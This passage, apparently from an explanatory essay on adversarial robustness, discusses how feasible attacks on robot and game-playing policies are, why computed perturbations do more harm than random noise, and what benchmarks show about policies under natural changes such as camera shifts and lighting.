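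There are reasons to think q is small. An attack makes a policy choose badly, but policies also choose badly without being attacked, and the investigator may find no trace of a perturbation. If the robot stores its camera pictures in 8 bits, a change of 0.001 disappears from the recording, and a recording made before the tampering wouldn't contain a change of any size. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but discarded the answers because they were spread so evenly around the middle of the scale.

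Someone also has to report the attack. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), the AI Incident Database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, and includes harms such as discrimination and misinformation. It is therefore more likely to contain publicly visible harm than an intrusion a company found in its own logs. Reporting rules for agents are still developing, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) specifically addresses security incidents in which an agent has been compromised.

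Spam and phishing provide better evidence, because filters process enormous numbers of messages and many attackers have a financial reason to evade them. If using gradients were the easiest way past a filter, someone would probably have been caught doing it by now. This supports the general claim that attackers prefer simple methods, but we can't infer from it how they will approach robots whose other weaknesses have been fixed.

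### Rating attackers with the car industry's method

Carmakers can't wait for an incident record before deciding what to defend against. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles published in 2021, tells them to rate how feasible each attack is. One of its methods uses five factors:

- the time needed to prepare and carry out the attack;
- the attacker's expertise;
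- the knowledge of the product that the attack requires, from public to strictly confidential;
- the window of opportunity, meaning how easily and for how long the attacker can reach the target;
- the equipment, from standard tools to custom-built devices.

Each factor gets points, with more points for a harder attack. In the standard's example scale, a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

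The ratings below are illustrative and don't describe any particular product. In the first row, the car has a locked computer and secret weights. Several experts need up to six months to break in, recover the weights and develop the attack. They use specialised equipment and have few chances to reach the victim's car.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
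|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, secret weights | 17 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 46 | very low |
| Full access, public weights | 17 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 39 | very low |
| Full access, secret weights, AI-assisted break-in | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 28 | very low |
| Full access, public weights, AI-assisted break-in | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 18 | medium |
| The same, through a security hole within radio range | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | high |
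| Someone who covers a camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | high |

In this example, publishing the weights removes seven points but doesn't change the rating, because the attacker still has to break in. AI assistance removes 18 points, on the assumption that it cuts the work to a month and lets one proficient person replace the experts. With both changes, the work takes a week and the attack becomes moderately feasible. If the product also has a vulnerability that anyone nearby can exploit, like the one in Unitree's robots, the full-access attack gets the same feasibility rating as an attack with a piece of tape.

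A feasibility rating doesn't measure whether anyone would want to carry out the attack. Under the standard, analysts rate the possible harm separately and combine the two ratings into a risk rating. A covered camera may only make a car stop, whereas the small perturbations in the openpilot study made the car accelerate into the one in front.

The harm also affects the earlier break-even formula, p > c / (c + g), where c is how much a defence loses without an attack and g is how much it gains under one. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust one has accuracy A − z, and an error caused by an attacker does k times as much harm as an ordinary error. In the cost model of Raff and colleagues, ignoring the cost of training, c = z and g = k(A − z).

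With A = 0.95 and z = 0.05, attacks must make up more than 5.3% of inputs if both kinds of error are equally harmful. If an error caused by an attack is a thousand times as harmful, one input in 18,000 is enough. But both figures assume that an attacker who can't fool the robust model gives up, and an intruder inside the car's computer may be able to alter the commands instead.

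## What the attacks show about brittle policies

Software testers often feed a program inputs that no customer would send, because a crash reveals a fault wherever the input came from. Attacks on observations can expose faults in a policy in the same way. The tester already has access to the policy and the simulator, so the test doesn't depend on whether an intruder could get in. But it is hard to tell what a failure in such a test implies about the policy in ordinary use.

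Let B be the set of disturbances that the tester allows over an episode, F the set of disturbances that make the policy fail, and D the disturbance that the policy happens to meet on a given day. A successful attack proves that B and F have at least one member in common. An operator would rather know

Pr(D ∈ F),

the probability that an ordinary disturbance causes a failure. Neither fact settles the other. The failures in B may all be patterns that never arise by chance, and ordinary disturbances may cause failures that lie outside B.

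### Why computed changes do more harm than noise

The linear model behind FGSM also shows how much weaker random noise is. Take a score that is a weighted sum of d inputs, where every weight w_i has the same size m but may be positive or negative. FGSM moves each input by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the score by εmd. If a coin toss picks each direction instead, the d terms average to zero. Each has a variance of ε²m², and the variances of independent terms add up to ε²m²d, so the typical size of the total is εm√d. The attacker therefore moves the score

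εmd / (εm√d) = √d

times as far as typical noise. This is the source of the factor of 168 for the Atari policies with 28,224 inputs. If the weights differ in size, the factor is Σ|w_i| / √(Σw_i²), which is smaller. A score that depended equally on only 100 of the inputs would have a factor of 10.

Running more trials with random noise hardly improves the chance of matching the attacker's effect. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the probability that coin tosses over d inputs reach a fraction f of that effect is at most exp(−f²d/2). With 28,224 inputs, the probability of reaching 5% of the effect is less than one in a quadrillion. Someone who tests a policy by adding noise to its pictures will in practice never try anything like the attacker's pattern.

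Kos and Song measured the gap on a Pong policy that reads frames of 42 × 42 pixels, for which √d is 42. FGSM did serious damage at 0.001, whereas noise didn't severely lower the score until some level between 0.02 and 0.05 per pixel, roughly 20 to 50 times as large. The agreement with 42 is partly luck, because Kos and Song reported only two noise levels and didn't look for the smallest harmful FGSM budget. Their noise also only brightened pixels, which raised the picture's average brightness, and a deep network isn't a weighted sum.

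The factor √d compares the effects of two kinds of change but doesn't measure how often a policy meets either, so it can't be turned into a probability of natural failure. The calculation also assumes that noise changes each pixel independently, whereas most natural disturbances change many pixels together. If a lamp brightens every pixel by β, the score changes by β Σ w_i. The score doesn't change if the positive and negative weights cancel, but if all the weights have the same sign, it changes as much as it would under an attacker with a budget of β.

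The effect of a disturbance also depends on whether it persists. Noise changes at every frame, so its effects on a moving robot mostly cancel out, but a camera that has slipped on its mount shifts every picture the same way. Two policies with the same √d can therefore have very different failure rates in use.

### Toppling a competition-tested robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues searched for plausible disturbances that would make a robot fail. They tested ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Its walking policy, trained by reinforcement learning, rarely failed in the field and had helped team CERBERUS win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest held in real underground environments.

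The researchers chose three kinds of disturbance and used their experience of field robotics to limit each one. Commands could set a speed of up to 0.5 metres a second in any horizontal direction and a turning rate of up to 0.5 radians a second. The robot's estimate of its roll, pitch and yaw could be wrong by up to 3°. Forces of up to 15 newtons could act on the feet. No disturbance could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in a time step of 0.02 seconds, so an orientation error needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°. The researchers left the joint sensors alone because modern ones have negligible errors.

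They then trained a second neural network, the adversary, to choose the disturbances. It received the same observations as the walking policy and learned by trial and error in a simulator. It lost reward for every step the robot stayed up and gained some for making the robot tilt, shake or overload its motors. A penalty on the adversary's weights kept its output smooth. Without the penalty, the output tended to jump between extremes, unlike real sensor errors.

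Unlike the full-access attacker, this adversary used no gradients from the walking policy and needed only to run it in simulation. The estimated orientation was the only observation it could alter, but it also controlled commands and forces. Its limits were based on what happens in the field, whereas the usual budget ε is based on which changes people fail to notice.

For the test on the real robot, the adversary used only commands and orientation errors, since the researchers couldn't reproduce the simulated forces precisely. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot fell over in simulation. The real robot lost its balance in the same way, and the researchers triggered an early stop before it hit the ground. When they reduced the orientation errors to 2°, the robot stayed up in simulation and in reality. A different attack might still succeed at 2°, because this one was just the 3°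 attack scaled down.

Errors of this size occur naturally. On a flat indoor floor, the robot's orientation estimate differed from motion-capture measurements by up to almost 3°, and the error tends to be larger on uneven or slippery ground. However, these natural errors were not timed to unbalance the robot, and they did not coincide with hostile commands. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible", but they did not estimate how often one would occur.

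Within these limits, orientation errors, commands or forces alone did not topple the robot, but any two of them together did. A tester who altered only the observations, as most of the literature does, would have missed this weakness. The result is also evidence against observation attacks being a threat to this robot, at least when the attacker can alter only the orientation estimate and must keep the error below 3°.

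### Failures that ordinary tests miss

Shi and colleagues also trained a much simpler walking policy without random pushes. An adversary that could push the simulated robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each axis toppled it every time. Four standard push tests with the same maximum force, including a constant push and full-strength pushes in random directions, caused no falls in 1,000 trials.

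If a test finds no failures in 1,000 independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3% per trial. That result is compatible with a successful attack, because the policy has a weakness that a learned adversary finds reliably and random pushes seldom or never hit. Even a low failure rate may matter if the robot is pushed often. At 0.3% per push, a robot that people bumped into ten times a day would fall about once a month.

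People did not find the weakness easily either. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, using joysticks to push it and change its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds in their respective attacks. For comparison, the researchers trained an adversary that couldn't see the joint readings and could change its output only five times a second. It toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds on average. Five minutes is a short time to learn an unfamiliar task, so the contest is better evidence of what casual testing finds than of what an expert could find in a week.

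The adversary's goal mattered as much as its skill. An adversary trained only to minimise the walking policy's reward made the robot walk badly but didn't make it fall. That reward mostly measures how closely the robot follows its speed commands, so an adversary can lower it a lot without causing an accident. Many attacks on simulated robots are scored by lost reward, so their results may be a poor guide to falls and collisions.

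Training with random pushes of up to 100 newtons helped a policy withstand stronger attacks, but an adversary with the same maximum force still toppled it. Further training against the adversary helped more. For the competition policy, the researchers replaced the random disturbances with the learned adversary in 5% of cases. New adversaries trained against the improved policy failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and the real robot stayed up while an operator also pushed it. The improved policy followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

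In one deliberately simple experiment, adversarial training gave narrower protection. The policy trained against an adversary that could push towards only one side, and the next adversary toppled it by pushing towards the other side.

Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated robot that used model predictive control, a conventional method that plans movements with a physical model of the robot. This kind of weakness is therefore not limited to neural networks, and a failed test alone doesn't show that a learned policy is worse than a conventional controller.

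### What surviving an attack proves

A policy can pass an attack test because the attack was poor. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small grid world. The best and worst routes pass through the same square, and both move right from it. An attack that always pushes the agent off its preferred action stops it from moving right, and so keeps it away from the worst outcome. The researchers instead train a policy to seek the lowest possible reward, then perturb the agent's observations so that the agent imitates that policy. In most of the Atari games and simulated robots they tried, this lowered the reward further than earlier attacks did.

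A poorly tuned attack can also make an agent seem more robust than it is. Guo and colleagues' automated search doubled the measured damage to a world-model agent in Atari games. On simulated control tasks, it raised the average loss from 0.319 to 0.682 on their normalised scale. The agents were the same in both cases, so anyone who had used only the weaker attacks would have thought them twice as robust.

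The smallest budget at which an attack succeeds is therefore an upper limit on the policy's true threshold. It is still useful for comparing policies if the tester searches equally hard for attacks on each one. Shi and colleagues compared policies this way, lowering the maximum force until each policy stayed upright.

### Training against small perturbations

Zhang and colleagues, who gave the state-adversarial setting its formal treatment, also proposed a way to train policies for it. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of its future return from action a in state s, and a* the action it prefers when it sees s correctly. The training loss gains the penalty

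max { max over ŝ in B(s), a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }.

The inner maximum is reached at the permitted observation ŝ where some other action comes closest to overtaking a*, or overtakes it by the most. Training lowers this maximum until a* leads by at least a margin c at every permitted observation. Beyond that margin the penalty stops falling, so training does not push the agent to become even less sensitive.

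In their study of real-time attacks, Tekgul and colleagues tested two agents trained by this method. In Pong at ε = 0.01, the agent won every point under all five attacks, each of which had beaten the ordinary agent almost completely. At ε = 0.02, about five brightness levels, its average score was between −14.6 and −21, the lowest possible. The agent playing Freeway declined more gently. It scored 30 without an attack, four points less than the ordinary agent, and still about 30 at ε = 0.02, then about 21 at ε = 0.05. A single test at 0.01 would have missed this difference. (The robust agents also read one frame at a time instead of four, so the comparison with the ordinary agents isn't exact.)

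Kos and Song had earlier retrained their Pong agent on perturbed frames. It learned to withstand FGSM perturbations both larger and smaller than those used in training, and training with enough random noise also helped. They then mapped the policy's chosen action as they altered one frame along the FGSM direction and one random direction. The map was a patchwork of small regions before retraining and seemed even more fragmented afterwards. One frame is weak evidence, but it suggests that a policy can learn to withstand the attack it is tested against without its actions becoming less sensitive to small changes in general.

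### Brightness, blur and a shifted picture

Robust training would be more valuable if it also protected a policy against natural changes. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested this in Atari games by changing the brightness and contrast of the image, blurring it, adding compression artefacts, rotating it slightly, shifting it by a pixel or two, and slightly changing its perspective. None of these changes required knowledge of the policy, although Korkmaz chose their strength separately for each game.

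Ordinary policies did badly. In Pong, shifting the image by two pixels one way and one pixel the other made the policy lose every point, and so did a mild blur. A 3° rotation caused 99% of the possible loss.

Korkmaz then compared ordinary policies with two kinds of robustly trained ones, including those of Zhang and colleagues. At the original strengths, nearly every change made nearly every policy collapse, so the comparison is not very informative. Where there was a clear difference, the robust policies did better. In the game BankHeist, for example, blur caused 98% of the possible loss for the ordinary policy and almost none for one of the robust policies.

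The evidence against robust training comes from a second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strengths. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 barely affected the ordinary policy but made the robust one collapse. If these numbers are steps on the usual scale of 255, as the other settings suggest, the smallest harmful change is 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is just above the 0.01 at which Tekgul and colleagues found their robust Pong agent safe. The two results are consistent if robust training protects a policy up to a certain budget and leaves it fragile just above that.

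Korkmaz suggests that training against computed perturbations does not necessarily help with brightness changes because the two alter the image differently. Computed perturbations mostly consist of fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel, while brightness changes affect the whole image. Korkmaz later repeated the claim that ordinary policies withstand natural changes better than robustly trained ones in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*.

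A robustness score at one ε is weak evidence about how a policy will handle natural disturbances, whether the score is high or low. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 robust training methods under 273 combinations of disturbance and strength, including changes to observations, actions and physics. On average, the robust methods did better than the standard ones, though both became much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, in machine learning more broadly, training against small bounded perturbations doesn't give similar protection against lighting, weather or camera defects.

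### Robot models under changed conditions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how natural changes affect vision-language-action models. It uses 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, made by changing the camera view, lighting, background, object layout, image noise, wording of the instruction or starting position of the arm. Nobody optimised these changes against a particular model.

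The model π0 succeeded in 94% of the original tasks. Its success rate was 85% under changed lighting and 69% under changed layouts, but only 14% when the main camera had moved and 6% when the arm started in a different position. The camera could move up to twice as far away or swing up to 75° around the scene, so failures at the far end of that range are not very surprising.

A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot when the main camera was moved. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, succeeded in 56% of tasks, while a version without one succeeded in 10%. The wrist camera also seems to explain much of the resistance to changes in lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks.

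Newer models do better overall. The models in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), *ΔWAM* (2026) and *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) succeed on between 82% and 90% of the changed tasks. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) reaches only 69% and has an unusual pattern of strengths. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus.

| Model | All changes | Camera view | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, tested by Fei and colleagues | 69.6% | 56.4% | 88.7% |
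| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| *MachEmbodied-U0* | 82.5% | 70.2% | 97.6% |
| *ΔWAM* | 87.8% | 60.9% | 86.8% |
| *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* | 89.6% | 84.8% | 98.4% |

The first two models have almost the same overall score, but one handles camera movement better and the other handles lighting changes better, so the choice between them should depend on which change an operator expects. ΔWAM has one of the highest overall scores but does little better than OpenVLA-OFT when the camera moves, and it succeeds in only 58% of tasks with a changed layout.

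Training on varied scenes can remove a particular weakness. It raised the success rate with moved cameras from 58% to 95% for the model in *ZimaBlue* (2026), and from 56% to 93% for a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues retrained. But the second improvement did not carry over to another benchmark. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot policies on eight tasks with 42 kinds of change, some present from the start and others introduced during the run. With changes present from the start, the retrained OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.2% of cases, and the version without varied training in 59.3%. The model learned to handle the changes it was trained on and gained little elsewhere, which is also the problem with robust training against small perturbations.

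Success on unchanged tasks was also a poor guide to robustness. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy both succeeded in about 98% of these tasks, but under fixed changes to the camera and the image, FastWAM's success rate fell to 5% and Cosmos Policy's to 71%. When researchers removed an object, some policies still made grasping motions or reached for the place where it had stood during training. Fei and colleagues saw the same behavior when they moved objects, and conclude that the models had learned positions more than objects.

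A change during the run can be harder or easier to handle than the same change beforehand. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), one model's success rate fell from 71% to 43% when the change came partway through. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the model LingBot-VA did worse when the target location moved during the run rather than beforehand. It did much better when the camera moved during the run, succeeding 61% of the time instead of 6%, presumably because it had already done part of the task with the familiar view.

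Liu and colleagues also tested four of these models in their patch experiments. Under the optimised patches, π0 did worst, followed by FastWAM, Cosmos Policy and OpenVLA-OFT. Under the fixed changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the order was the same except that the last two swapped places. Performance under attack may therefore partly indicate natural robustness, but with only four models, agreement this close would occur by chance one time in six.

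### Light and camera position on real robots

Simulators may exaggerate or understate these effects. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulator with more realistic images, policies succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs under different shadows and colour temperatures and across a 500-fold range of brightness. They tolerated movements of the external camera fairly well but often needed the wrist camera to stay close to its usual position, so a wrist camera that protects a robot against a moved external camera is also a weak point.

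Tests on real robots also show that a change in viewpoint can do more harm than a change in light. In *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), dimming the room from about 300 to 27 lux lowered a robot's successes only from 49 to 46 out of 50 trials. Rotating the camera by about 13° lowered them to 11. With the camera rotated, the robot still swept up a cylinder in eight of ten trials, but it never placed an object or pressed a button successfully.

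The result for light may be due more to the camera than to the policy. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a low-cost robot arm before and after a similar drop in light. The cameras adjusted automatically, so the images the policies received were barely darker. A test of robustness to light therefore needs to report how much the policy's images changed as well as how bright the room was.

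How much the viewpoint matters also depends on the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained robots with several camera views and tested them with views they hadn't seen. The robots succeeded in hanging headphones on a stand, which requires precise alignment, in 5 of 30 trials with ordinary training and 14 of 30 with a method designed for changing views. With the same method, they handled a laptop lid successfully in all 30 trials.

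### When "brittle" is the right word

A policy can fairly be called brittle if it often fails under changes that its users should expect. The camera tests show this kind of brittleness. Cameras get knocked and remounted, and with the camera rotated only 13°, the robot failed in 39 of 50 trials, although nobody had searched for a harmful angle. Policies that reach for an object's old position after someone has moved it are also brittle.

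FGSM's success at 0.001 doesn't on its own meet the standard for calling the Pong policy brittle, because the same policy withstood noise 20 times as large. The attack shows that a tiny computed change to a normal observation can flip the policy's choice of action, so "sensitive to computed perturbations" is a more accurate description. Korkmaz's shifted pictures are a less clear case. An Atari emulator never shifts its picture, so training never taught the policy to handle shifts, but a policy that used a real camera and failed in this way would be brittle.

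ANYmal's policy is brittle in a limited sense. Every disturbance that toppled it was of a realistic size, and tests on the real robot confirmed the simulation results, but the robot fell only when errors and commands combined in a particular sequence. Researchers could estimate how often that happens by replaying recorded estimation errors and ordinary speed commands for many simulated hours and counting the falls.
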